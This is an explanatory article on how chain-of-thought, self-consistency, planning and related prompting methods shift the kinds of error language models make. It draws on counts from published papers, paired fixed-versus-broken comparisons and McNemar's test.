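# How Chain-of-Thought, Self-Consistency and Related Prompting Methods Change the Errors Language Models Make

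## The prompting methods and the kinds of error they act on

A large language model is a program that continues text. Prompting methods are ways of wording its input to improve the continuation without changing the model. The best known is chain-of-thought prompting (CoT), which gets a model to write out steps before its answer. Other methods have the model answer many times and take a vote, plan first, hand part of the work to a calculator, or check what it wrote. Researchers introduced most of them in 2022 and 2023 and judged them by how many more questions a model got right. The questions a model still gets wrong may differ from those it missed before, and it may get them wrong in different ways.

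### How a model produces an answer

Models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. A decoding procedure picks one and appends it, and the model runs again on the longer text. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, accordingly treat a model as a probability distribution over strings. For a prompt x and an output y of n tokens, that means:

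p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Every token a model generates depends on the ones before it. If the model writes that a cyclist's second stop came at mile 45, then 45 is part of the input for everything that follows.

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so in principle the same prompt always gives the same output. Temperature sampling instead draws each token at random, after using a setting called the temperature, T, to sharpen or flatten the probabilities. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At T = 1 these stay the same, and at T = 0.5 they become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. As T approaches 0, the top token's probability approaches 1, which is why papers often describe greedy decoding as "temperature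 0". The answer from greedy decoding need not be the modal answer, which is the one the model gives most often over many samples of the same question.

The methods here matter most for non-reasoning models. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, define reasoning models as those trained with reinforcement learning (which rewards successful outputs) to think in long chains of thought before answering. A non-reasoning model is one without that training, or a hybrid model running with its optional reasoning mode off. Sprague and colleagues point out that chat models such as Llama 3.1 already write out steps by default on reasoning problems, because their later training contains so much CoT. Some hybrids also write a little reasoning with the mode off. Anyone who wants a direct answer, meaning one with no written reasoning before it, therefore has to ask for it and check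 that the output contains no reasoning before the answer.

### Three procedures on one word problem

Henry stops twice on a 60-mile bike trip, first after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. How far does he ride between the stops? The second stop is at mile 45, so he rides 25 miles.

The problem comes from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) includes several attempts at the problem by PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model.

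The older way to pose such a problem was a few-shot prompt, which gave some example questions with only their answers, followed by the new question. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, kept the examples and added the working to each answer. In the paper's opening example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. The working, that 2 cans of 3 make 6 balls and 5 + 6 = 11, comes before the answer, 11. Their prompt for most word problems has eight such examples. Henry's problem goes after the eighth, and the model continues the pattern. This method is few-shot CoT, which Wei and colleagues used with greedy decoding. It fails on Henry's problem. PaLM writes that he rode 60 miles and stopped after 20, then subtracts and answers 40, leaving out the second stop.

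The working has to come before the answer to improve accuracy. Wei and colleagues tested this on GSM8K with LaMDA, a 137-billion-parameter Google model. It solved 14.3% of the problems when the examples in the prompt put the working first, 6.1% when they put it after the answer, and 6.5% when they included no working.

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, removed the examples. Their zero-shot CoT runs the model twice. For the question about Henry, the first prompt would be the question followed by "Let's think step by step". The second would repeat the first prompt, then add the model's response and the words "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". The model completes that sentence, and a script takes the first number it finds. The method is attractive because it uses the same trigger phrase for every task. The script is the weak point,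 because it would record 375 even if the completion read "probably 375 and 376".

Self-consistency, the method of Wang and Wei's team, uses the same few-shot CoT prompt but samples many chains instead of decoding one greedily. It then discards the reasoning and returns the most common final answer. In the main experiments, the team sampled 40 chains per question, at a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7 depending on the model. They print two of PaLM's sampled chains for the Henry question. One subtracts both 20 and 15 from 60, and the other places the second stop at mile 45 and subtracts 20. Both arrive at 25, so if 25 is the most common answer across all the samples, self-consistency returns it instead of the 40 from greedy decoding. The method relies on the assumption that correct chains agree on an answer more often than faulty ones do. It needs answers that a program can match, such as numbers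 or option letters, and it does not check the reasoning.

Three more families of prompts come up later. Planning prompts ask the model to make a plan and then carry it out. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) did this in *Plan-and-Solve Prompting* by replacing Kojima's phrase with an instruction to understand the problem and "devise a plan" first. Tool-using prompts have the model write a program or formula that separate software then runs. Self-correction prompts ask the model to find and fix mistakes in an answer it has already given.

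### The original gains

| Method | Model | Benchmark | Baseline | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot CoT | PaLM 540B | GSM8K | Few-shot direct answer | 17.9% | 56.9% |
| Few-shot CoT | GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) | GSM8K | Few-shot direct answer | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| Zero-shot CoT | GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) | GSM8K | Zero-shot direct answer | 10.4% | 40.7% |
| Zero-shot CoT | GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) | MultiArith | Zero-shot direct answer | 17.7% | 78.7% |
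| Self-consistency | PaLM 540B | GSM8K | Greedy few-shot CoT | 56.5% | 74.4% |
| Self-consistency | GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) | GSM8K | Greedy few-shot CoT | 60.1% | 78.0% |

Every model in the table is long obsolete, but these figures explain why the methods spread so fast. On MultiArith, another set of multi-step word problems, adding a five-word phrase to the prompt raised accuracy by 61 points.

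Wei and colleagues saw gains from chain-of-thought prompting only at around 100 billion parameters. The method lowered a 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3's accuracy on GSM8K from 4.0% to 2.4%, and the smaller models they examined wrote fluent chains that made no sense. Kojima and colleagues found no benefit on commonsense questions.

Some of the baselines were also suspiciously weak. One of Kojima's tasks asks whether a coin is still heads up after a series of flips. Direct answers scored 12.8% and zero-shot CoT 91.4%. Guessing on a yes-or-no question should get about half right, so many of the direct outputs cannot have been a plain yes or no. Changing the closing phrase to "The answer is" raised direct answers to 53.8% and lowered CoT to 87.8%, so more than half of the apparent gain was an artefact of wording. The arithmetic results depended much less on the wording. The same change raised direct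 answers on MultiArith only from 17.7% to 22.7%.

Sprague and colleagues collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers that tested CoT against direct answering. CoT's average gain was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On other tasks, accuracy averaged 56.8% with CoT and 56.1% without it.

In late 2026 these prompts still matter for small, cheap or fast models without reasoning training, and for hybrid models running with reasoning off, though several flagship models no longer let users turn reasoning off. Alibaba Cloud lists DeepSeek V3.1 and V3.2 as hybrids with thinking disabled by default. Together AI, which hosts open models, suggests in its *reasoning overview* turning reasoning off for simple queries that need a faster, cheaper response.

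### Eight kinds of error

Wei and colleagues read 50 of LaMDA's incorrect chains of thought on GSM8K and sorted them by the edit needed to correct each one. The first three rows below use their categories. The other rows cover failures outside arithmetic.

| Kind of error | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation slip | The expression is right and the arithmetic is wrong | 3 × 25 × 8 = 300 (it is 600) |
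| Missing step | The chain is sound but leaves out a step the answer needs | One recipe has 20 instructions and another has twice as many; the chain works out 40 for the second and never adds the 20 |
| Misreading of the question | The chain solves a different problem from the one in the prompt | Of 110 coins, 30 more are gold than silver; the chain subtracts 30 from 110 and calls the result silver |
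| False factual claim | The output contains an untrue statement about the world | Albany, Georgia is the most populous Albany in the US |
| Broken instruction | The output violates an explicit requirement | The output names two options where the question allows one |
| Biased answer | Something irrelevant pulls the answer, such as a stereotype or a user's guess | The model picks option A because the user mentioned leaning towards A |
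| False alarm | A classifier flags a case that is really negative | The model labels a harmless message as dangerous |
| Overconfident error | The answer is wrong and the confidence attached to it is high | A wrong date, with a stated certainty of 95% |

The three arithmetic examples are LaMDA's own, from Wei and colleagues, and the Albany claim is PaLM's, from the self-consistency paper.

Misunderstanding the problem is the most common error in arithmetic. Of the 50 chains, 4 needed only a calculator to fix and 11 needed one more step, while 27 needed substantial rewriting, almost always because of a misunderstanding. The other 8 were worded correctly but had a wrong number in an equation, which Wei and colleagues call a symbol mapping error. Later work tends to drop that last category. The Plan-and-Solve team tested zero-shot CoT on 100 GSM8K problems and got 46 wrong answers, of which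 7 had calculation errors, 12 had missing steps and 27 had misunderstandings. Misunderstandings were therefore 59% of the errors, close to the 54% that Wei and colleagues found with a different model. *Achieving >97% on GSM8K* (2024) uses the same three categories and also names misunderstanding as the main factor limiting CoT.

The sorting takes judgement. Henry's 40, for example, may come from a missing step, since adding a line that subtracts 15 corrects the chain. It may also come from a misreading, with the distance left after the first stop taken for the distance between the stops. Two careful annotators could disagree. A more awkward limit is that the sorting needs a written chain. A wrong direct answer is just a number, so nobody can tell from it whether a slip or a misreading caused it.

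These kinds of error also overlap. A model can misread a question and be 95% sure of its answer. A chain of reasoning can also contain a false claim and still reach the right answer. For example, one of PaLM's sampled answers about Albany gives slightly wrong populations for the two cities but correctly concludes that the one in Georgia is not the larger. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (Anand, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 300 papers, lists hallucinated reasoning of this sort among the failures that recur across the field.

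### Random and systematic errors

Any of these errors can be random or systematic, and sampling the same question many times at a moderate temperature helps show which. The error is random if the wrong answers come and go or scatter over several values, and systematic if the same wrong answer keeps returning. Henry's 40 looks random, since two sampled chains got 25, but two samples are too few to be sure. Wei's and Kojima's teams used only a single greedy run for most of their results, and one such run cannot distinguish random errors from systematic ones.

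Hägele and colleagues express the distinction statistically, writing error as bias² + variance. On a multiple-choice question, bias is the tendency to pick one particular wrong option, and variance is the tendency to pick inconsistently. They measured reasoning models, so only their definition carries over here. This section uses "systematic" instead of "biased" because a biased answer means something else in the table above.

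Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) give the best count for non-reasoning models in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They tested Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on trivia and science questions. For every wrong greedy answer, they drew 15 more samples at a temperature of 0.5. If all 16 answers meant the same thing, they called the error self-consistent, and otherwise inconsistent. Inconsistent errors fell sharply as models grew, while self-consistent errors held steady or rose slightly. A larger model therefore makes fewer mistakes, but a greater share of them are self-consistent.

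Self-consistent errors are mostly specific to one model. Llama3.1-70B made the same error just as consistently on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. An error counts as self-consistent only if it appears in all 15 samples, but a wrong answer that appears in 14 would still win a vote. Tan's figures therefore understate how many errors recur often enough to survive a vote.

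## How a rise in accuracy can hide new errors

PaLM's GSM8K score rose from 17.9% with direct answers to 56.9% with CoT, but these scores don't show how many problems it got right with direct answers and wrong with CoT. That hardly matters for a gain of 39 points, since at most 17.9% of the problems could have gone from right to wrong. It matters much more when the gain is small. Outside mathematics, logic and symbolic tasks, Sprague and colleagues found average scores of 56.1% without CoT and 56.8% with it. On a benchmark with those scores, anywhere from none to 43% of all the problems could have gone from right to wrong with CoT.

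### Fixed and broken answers

To find out whether a rise in accuracy hides new errors, an evaluator has to run both methods on the same questions and compare the results question by question. Each question then falls into one of four cells, depending on which methods, if any, answered it correctly. In the invented example below, direct answering gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, and CoT gets 680.

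| | CoT right | CoT wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer right | 530 | 70 (broken) | 600 |
| Direct answer wrong | 150 (fixed) | 250 | 400 |
| Total | 680 | 320 | 1,000 |

The 530 questions that both methods get right count towards both scores, so they cancel:

change in accuracy = (530 + 150)/1,000 − (530 + 70)/1,000 = (fixed − broken)/all questions = 8 points

An 8-point gain shows only that CoT fixed 80 more answers than it broke. It could have fixed 80 and broken none, or fixed 400 and broken 320. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Mitra and Mahmud, 2026) calls the sum of fixed and broken answers "churn". Here it is 220, or 22% of the questions. Churn matters most to people who already rely on the old method. If they had checked that it handled those 600 questions, switching to CoT would break 70 of those answers without warning. The same table can compare any two methods, including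 a vote over many chains and a single chain, where voting also does worse on some questions.

### McNemar's test

Some of these changes happen by chance. The statistician Quinn McNemar published a test for paired results like these in 1947, and *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to language models. If two methods are equally accurate, a question whose result changes is as likely to go from wrong to right as from right to wrong, like the toss of a fair coin. The test therefore uses only the changed questions and computes the p-value, which is the probability that the same number of coin tosses would split at least as unevenly.

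*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) has a small example with 20 questions, of which the new method fixes 8 and breaks 1. Nine coin tosses can come out in 512 ways, and 20 of those are at least as lopsided as 8 to 1, so p = 20/512 = 0.039. McNemar's original version is an approximation. It computes

(fixed − broken)² / (fixed + broken)

and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. For 8 and 1 this gives 5.4 and a p-value of 0.020, about half the exact one, so the exact version is safer when few answers change. For the invented 150 and 70 it gives 29.1, and p is below one in a million. Even on large benchmarks the choice of version can decide a close call. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compares two models that are 0.46 points apart on 10,042 questions. The approximation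 gives p = 0.049 and the exact test 0.054, on either side of the customary 0.05.

Churn also makes a small gain harder to establish. By the standard formula that Kotawala uses, a test with 22% churn needs about 260 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting an 8-point gain at p < 0.05. Detecting a 1-point gain with the same churn takes about 17,000 questions, more than the 12,032 in MMLU-Pro, a large exam-style benchmark.

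Two methods can behave differently even when the p-value is high. With 200 fixed and 200 broken answers, p is 1, though 400 results have changed. Kübler and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B with a compressed version of itself on 25,282 questions. Accuracy moved by 0.04 points, while 8.7% of the individual scores flipped, which is about 2,200 questions. Compression did not cause all of these flips. Running the original model twice with the same command flipped 1.3% of the scores, because small rounding differences in the hardware can change the output even at temperature 0. A comparison of two prompts will therefore show some fixed and broken answers that the change of prompt did not cause. Running the old prompt twice gives a rough estimate of how many.

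### Error rates and error shares

Now suppose that someone could sort every error in the invented example by its cause, even for the direct answers.

| Kind of error | Direct answers | Rate | Share | CoT | Rate | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation slip | 250 | 25% | 62.5% | 90 | 9% | 28% |
| Misreading | 100 | 10% | 25% | 150 | 15% | 47% |
| False claim | 50 | 5% | 12.5% | 80 | 8% | 25% |
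| All errors | 400 | 40% | 100% | 320 | 32% | 100% |

CoT removes 160 calculation slips and adds 50 misreadings and 30 false claims. The accuracy figure registers only that there are 80 fewer errors.

Counting fixed and broken answers also misses some new errors. There are 80 more misreadings and false claims than before, but CoT broke only 70 answers, so at least 10 of the additional errors must come from the 250 questions that both methods get wrong. In those cases CoT replaced a calculation slip with a different mistake, and the two-by-two table counts the questions as unchanged.

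The rate of an error is its count divided by the number of questions, and its share is its count divided by the total number of errors. Both rose for misreadings in this example, but a share can grow while the rate falls. Suppose instead that CoT had cut calculation slips from 250 to 90, misreadings from 100 to 90 and false claims from 50 to 45. Misreadings would then make up 40% of the 225 remaining errors, up from 25%, even though their rate had dropped from 10% to 9%. The larger share would not mean that CoT makes the model misread more questions.

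Researchers who sort a sample of wrong answers usually report each error type's share of the errors, which is easy to mistake for its rate across all problems. Multiplying the share by the overall error rate gives that rate. Misunderstandings made up 59% of the errors in the Plan-and-Solve sample and 54% in Wei and colleagues' sample of LaMDA chains. But LaMDA got 85.7% of GSM8K wrong, so misunderstandings affected roughly 46 in every 100 problems, compared with 27 for the later model used in Plan-and-Solve.

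Some evidence from a recent model suggests that the errors a prompt change removes can differ in kind from those it adds. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens of meaningless made-up words before MMLU-Pro questions and gave them to GPT-5.4 with reasoning off. Average accuracy fell by 2.1 points, with some questions getting easier and others harder. They then used a language model to label the errors on questions whose accuracy had shifted by more than 20%. Calculation errors made up 37% of the errors that disappeared and 62% of those that appeared, while solving the wrong problem fell from 21% to 6%. However, a block of nonsense is not a reasoning prompt, and these figures are again shares of errors, not counts.

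### When some errors cost more than others

Accuracy treats all wrong answers as equally bad. An alternative is to give each kind of error a cost, multiply by the number of such errors and add up. Suppose that in the invented example a calculation slip or a misreading costs 1 and a false claim costs 5, perhaps because readers are likely to believe it and pass it on:

- direct answers: 250 + 100 + 5 × 50 = 600
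- CoT: 90 + 150 + 5 × 80 = 640

Accuracy has risen by 8 points, but the total penalty for errors has risen too. Someone who minds false claims this much should keep the direct answers.

The factor of 5 is arbitrary, but the decision does not need an exact figure. If a false claim is w times as bad as a slip, the weighted error total is 350 + 50w for direct answers and 240 + 80w for CoT. The totals are equal when w is 110/30, or about 3.7. CoT is the better choice below that value, and direct answers are better above it. Deciding whether a false claim is more than about four times as bad as a slip is usually easier than choosing an exact weight. For a classifier, the more serious errors may be false alarms, whose number also depends on where the operator sets the threshold.

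### Counts from real experiments

Papers on prompting mostly report totals, but a few from 2026 give paired counts.

*When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) compared direct answers with CoT on medical exam questions, using MedGemma-4B, a small medical model from Google. *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (Zhang, 2026) made the same comparison for vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Its questions asked about spatial relations, such as which of two objects is closer, and each had two options. Zhang counted the option with the higher probability as the model's answer, so no script had to extract an answer from the text.

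The other two papers test prompt changes that go beyond CoT. Mitra and Mahmud had GPT-5 rewrite the prompts for smaller models. In *SpatialSkill*, Zuo, Hu and colleagues (2026) built up a manual of written rules for relating aerial and street-level views of a city. Their system decides by question category whether to include the manual in the prompt and whether to ask for step-by-step reasoning, so the counts reflect the combined effect of the manual, the reasoning and the choice of when to use each.

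| Source | Model and change | Questions | Fixed | Broken | Change in accuracy | Exact McNemar p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadanandan and Behzadan | MedGemma-4B, direct to CoT | 4,183 | 512 | 750 | −5.7 points | below 0.001 |
| Zhang | Molmo-7B-D, direct to CoT | 2,850 | 373 | 421 | −1.7 points | 0.10 |
| Zuo and colleagues | Qwen3.5-4B, direct to manual | 528 | 87 | 61 | +4.9 points | 0.04 |
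| Zuo and colleagues | Gemma-3-4B, direct to manual | 528 | 70 | 56 | +2.7 points | 0.25 |
| Mitra and Mahmud | GPT-4o-mini, rewritten prompt on MMLU | 393 | 31 | 23 | +2.0 points | 0.34 |

In each of these comparisons, between 14% and 30% of the results changed, more than five times the net change. Only two of the five net changes are statistically significant at the 0.05 level. Gemma's gain from the manual, for instance, could easily be due to chance.

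Qwen's gain is more convincing, but it is uneven. Accuracy rose by 11.7 points on questions that need world knowledge and fell by 8.1 on those that combine several skills, although that fall amounts to only three questions. Zuo and colleagues also found that their system lengthened outputs most on the newly broken questions, to an average of 4.7 times their length without the system for Qwen and 8.3 times for Gemma.

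Zhang examined 3,014 answers from seven models that were right when given directly but wrong with CoT, all to questions about which of two overlapping shapes is in front. In 57% of these, the reasoning ended with a false statement about the shapes. In another 24%, the statement was true, but the model then picked the option that contradicts it. Neither error can happen in a direct answer, because it contains no statement about the shapes.

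Changing a prompt does not always introduce many new errors. On a task about removing private details from requests, Mitra and Mahmud found that a rewritten prompt for GPT-4.1 Mini fixed 10 of 38 answers and made no correct answers wrong.

### How far to trust the MedGemma result

The MedGemma comparison has the largest counts in the table and looks like the clearest case of CoT doing harm. Sadanandan and Behzadan report that accuracy fell from 47.6% to 41.9% and position bias doubled from 0.137 to 0.275. Position bias measures how far the distribution of letters the model chooses departs from the distribution of correct letters. Their explanation is that the model often identifies the right concept early but then reasons its way to a different answer.

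The scoring gives reason to doubt the 5.7-point loss with CoT. Outputs were limited to 256 tokens, a script took the first valid letter it found as the answer, and outputs with no valid letter counted as wrong. Sadanandan and Behzadan point out that the script found no letter in only 2.1% of the CoT outputs and 1.4% of the direct ones, a difference too small to explain the loss. But those percentages leave out any output that was cut off after a valid letter had appeared, because the script counted that letter as the answer.

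One of the paper's examples shows this. The question describes a white, curd-like patch in a baby's mouth, and the correct answer is D, candidiasis. The prompt asks the model to analyse each option. MedGemma starts with "A) Tuberculosis", which it calls rare in children, moves on to option B, and reaches the token limit before it gets to D. The recorded answer is A, though the model had not yet chosen an answer. In the two other CoT failures that the paper prints with lettered options, the recorded answer is also A, the option that the reasoning discusses first. A model with a real bias toward A would produce the same pattern, so three examples cannot show which explanation is correct.

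A script that mistakes a stray "A" for the model's answer would lower accuracy and raise position bias. It would also turn some wrong answers into correct ones by chance, since A is correct on 32% of the questions. Both the 750 and the 512 may therefore include questions on which MedGemma never reached a conclusion.

Some of the published numbers also disagree with each other. In the paper's counts of how often the model chose each letter, A rises from 45.9% of direct answers to 52.3% with CoT. Calculated the same way as the 0.137 position bias score for direct answers, the CoT score is about 0.20, so position bias rose by roughly half rather than doubling. The paper's two-by-two table also shows 1,511 questions that both methods got right. Adding the 750 that only direct answering got right gives a direct accuracy of 54.1%, compared with 47.6% in the main results. This second discrepancy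 is less serious than it looks, because the questions on which the methods agree affect neither the net loss of 238 answers nor McNemar's test.

Results from other models make a scoring problem more plausible. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) tested the prediction that CoT would lower three models' scores on two general multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and ARC-Challenge. When answers were extracted correctly, CoT either left scores unchanged or raised them by up to 4.6 points. Its effect could still be different for medical questions and a medical model.

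The size of the loss also depends on the baseline. When Sadanandan and Behzadan skipped text generation and took the option letter with the highest probability, MedGemma-4B scored 51.8%, better than with any of their prompts. Their experiment shows that CoT combined with a 256-token limit and a first-letter script does worse than a direct answer. To find out how many of the 750 answers the reasoning itself turned from right to wrong, they would need to rerun the experiment with a higher limit and a script that reads the final answer.

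## Written steps in arithmetic and logic: fewer slips, persistent misreadings

Arithmetic word problems are the easiest place to see how written steps change a model's errors. The gains from CoT are large, the answer is a single number, and a reader can check a wrong chain line by line to find where it failed.

### Why writing the steps down helps

To multiply 7 × 26, a model that answers directly has to produce 182 from the question alone. A model that writes steps can work out 7 × 2 = 14, multiply by 10 to get 140, work out 7 × 6 = 42, and add 140 and 42. *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to define CoT as a series of smaller questions, each built from the original question and the earlier answers. A model that has learned only single-digit products, multiplication by ten and addition could then solve 4 × 23, even if its training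 data contained no problem of that type.

The written text serves as working memory, like the paper on which a person does long multiplication. Once the model has written an intermediate result such as 140, it can use that number in any later step. Writing also allows more computation in sequence. A transformer, the kind of network behind these models, passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential operations it can carry out before producing an output. Each written token starts another pass through all the layers, with the results so far as input.

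Sprague and colleagues cite proofs, by Merrill and Sabharwal among others, that written steps extend what a transformer can compute. Some problems need a sequence of dependent operations that gets longer as the input grows. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, a transformer of fixed depth cannot solve all of these problems if it has to answer at once, but it can if it writes enough intermediate steps. The proofs concern what a network could do with the right weights, so they do not guarantee that a trained model will write the right steps.

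Wei and colleagues tried to separate the benefit of extra computation from the benefit of writing down intermediate results. They had LaMDA write a row of dots as long as the problem's equation before answering, which gave it extra computation but stored no results. LaMDA scored 6.4% on GSM8K this way, compared with 6.5% for direct answers and 14.3% for CoT. The content of the written steps therefore matters more than their length. But LaMDA was not trained to use dots, so the test cannot show that extra computation is useless by itself.

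If CoT helps by storing results, it should do little for problems that have no intermediate results. PaLM 540B fits this pattern. It solved 94.1% of single-operation word problems with or without CoT, but CoT raised its accuracy on the multi-step problems of MultiArith from 42.2% to 94.7%. On AddSub, a set of easy addition and subtraction problems, CoT lowered PaLM's accuracy from 93.9% to 91.9%. Kojima and colleagues also found that CoT slightly lowered GPT-3's accuracy on AddSub, from 72.2% to 69.6%.

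### One hard choice or several easier ones

Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, explain the benefit differently. They treat answering a question as choosing among N possible answers and estimate that a well-trained model's error grows in proportion to N^(2/d), where d is roughly the number of independent ways the inputs can differ. With more possible answers, inputs that need different answers lie closer together, so the model confuses them more easily.

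A chain of n steps with m options at each step can reach the same N = mⁿ answers. Its error is at most the sum of the errors at the separate steps, so the comparison is between:

- direct answer: N^(2/d)
- chain of n steps: n × m^(2/d)

If d is 4, error grows with the square root of the number of options. Choosing among 10,000 answers directly then gives an error of 100, while four choices among ten options each give 4 × √10, or about 12.6. With only four possible answers, the direct error is 2, and splitting the choice into two steps with two options each raises it to 2 × √2, or about 2.8. On this account, CoT helps with large tasks and hurts with small ones. The best size for each step is e^(d/2) options, or about 7 in this example, which means a chain of four or five steps for 10,000 answers. A much longer chain adds more error than it removes.

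The formula is only a rough guide, because its derivation gives upper limits for both errors, and comparing two upper limits does not prove which error is larger. The result also depends heavily on d. If d were 20, the best step would have about 22,000 options. N also isn't simply the number of options printed under a question. AQuA, a set of algebra problems, has five options per question, yet CoT raised GPT-3's accuracy on it from 24.8% to 35.8%. Presumably the model has to work out which of many possible numbers is the answer before it can match that number to a letter.

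Experiments on non-reasoning models give some support to the idea of a best length. Nadgir and colleagues used different prompts to vary how much Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote on GSM8K and on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and how much DeepSeek-V3 wrote on problems from the AIME, a harder competition. Error was mostly lowest at intermediate lengths, although the hardest group of AIME problems showed no clear optimum. The prompts may have changed more than the length, and Nadgir and colleagues do not regard the results as proof.

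### Where the gains appear

Sprague and colleagues surveyed the literature and also ran 14 models on 20 datasets. In both the survey and the experiments, CoT helped mainly with symbolic tasks, mathematics and logic. The gains in the experiments reached 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. On commonsense questions and reading comprehension, CoT and direct answers scored about the same.

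Thirteen of the datasets tested knowledge, commonsense or informal reasoning, giving 182 combinations of model and dataset. CoT produced a statistically significant gain in 59 of them, and 26 of those were on MMLU or MMLU-Pro, which cover many school and university subjects. Sprague and colleagues therefore split the questions in both benchmarks by whether the question or the model's output contained an equals sign. Questions with an equals sign accounted for as much as 95% of CoT's total gain on MMLU. On the rest, CoT and direct answers were almost equally accurate. The equals sign is a rough marker of mathematics, and because it may appear only in the output, it cannot be used to predict which questions need CoT.

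The same team then asked whether CoT helps more with planning, which turns a question into equations or logical statements, or with execution, which works them out. On GSM8K, the model's plan was a short Python program. In one condition the model answered straight after the plan, and in another it first worked through the plan in writing. For many models and datasets, the plan alone accounted for less than half of the gain over direct answers. Strong results required written execution, especially in mathematics, and running the program in separate software usually did better still.

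CoT therefore helps mainly by having the model write out steps and keep track of the results, which should reduce calculation slips and lost intermediate values. It helps much less with misreadings, because a model that has set up the wrong problem can carry out every step correctly and still get the wrong answer.

### The errors that remain

The errors in written chains fit this explanation. When Wei and colleagues used a calculator to recompute all the equations in PaLM 540B's chains, the model's GSM8K score rose only from 56.9% to 58.6%, which left about 96% of its errors in place.

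They also read 45 wrong answers from PaLM 62B, a smaller version of the model. Of these, 20 were misunderstandings, 18 lacked one step, and 7 had other faults. In one problem, Tracy cuts a 4-foot wire into 6-inch pieces, and the model multiplies 4 by 6 and answers 24. PaLM 540B converts the 4 feet to 48 inches and correctly answers 8. The larger model fixed many of the errors in all three groups, so a larger model can avoid some misreadings that CoT alone does not prevent.

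Kojima and colleagues noticed in GPT-3's MultiArith outputs that, with zero-shot CoT, the model tended to continue with unnecessary steps after reaching the correct answer and then change it to a wrong one. Sometimes it only rephrased the question and never started to reason. With few-shot CoT, it tended instead to fail on expressions that combine three numbers, such as (3 + 2) × 4.

In one of their commonsense examples, an extra step leads GPT-3 to a wrong answer. The question asks where a well-used toy car is likely to be, and GPT-3 gets it right when it answers directly. When it writes out steps, it first says the car is likely to be in a child's room, which is the correct option. It then adds that a child's room is likely to be in a house, and picks "house".

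Two teams counted errors by hand under different prompts. Wang and colleagues compared zero-shot CoT with their Plan-and-Solve prompt (PS) and a longer version (PS+) that adds instructions to list the variables, calculate intermediate results and pay attention to the arithmetic. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving >97% on GSM8K*, designed Deeply Understanding the Problems (DUP) specifically to reduce misreadings. DUP has the model extract the core question and the relevant facts before solving the problem.

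| Prompt | Model | GSM8K problems | Calculation slips | Missing steps | Misreadings | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CoT | GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) | 100 | 7 | 12 | 27 | 46 |
| PS | GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) | 100 | 7 | 10 | 26 | 43 |
| PS+ | GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) | 100 | 5 | 7 | 27 | 39 |
| Zero-shot CoT | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 300 | 6 | 12 | 64 | 82 |
| DUP | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 300 | 2 | 3 | 39 | 44 |

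PS+ reduced missing steps by five and calculation slips by two, and left the number of misreadings unchanged. These differences are small, and the sample probably exaggerates them. Accuracy rose by 7 points on the 100 sampled problems but by only 2.9 points on the whole benchmark, from 56.4% to 59.3%. The misreading category also included incoherent reasoning, so some of its 27 errors may not have been misreadings.

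With zero-shot CoT, misreadings made up 59% of GPT-3's errors and 78% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's. The share rose even though the newer model misread fewer problems (21 per 100 instead of 27), because calculation slips and missing steps fell even more.

DUP appears to have cut misreadings sharply, from 64 to 39, but the totals in this sample do not fit the accuracy that Zhong and colleagues report for the full benchmark. Zero-shot CoT solved 78.9% of all the problems, so a random 300 should contain about 63 errors, not 82. DUP solved 82.3%, which implies about 53 errors instead of 44. A fairer estimate multiplies each prompt's error shares by its error rate on the full benchmark:

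| Errors per 100 problems | Zero-shot CoT | DUP |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation slips | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Missing steps | 3.1 | 1.2 |
| Misreadings | 16.5 | 15.7 |

On this estimate, more than half of DUP's gain came from fewer missing steps, and misreadings hardly changed. Some of these figures are based on very small counts, so their exact values mean little. Still, the evidence that a prompt can prevent misreadings is much weaker than the raw counts suggest.

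The mix of errors reported also depends on who classifies them. Zhong and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 label the 82 zero-shot CoT errors, and it labeled 18 as calculation slips, while human readers found only 6. Using the automatic labels would make arithmetic look like a much larger part of the problem than it is.

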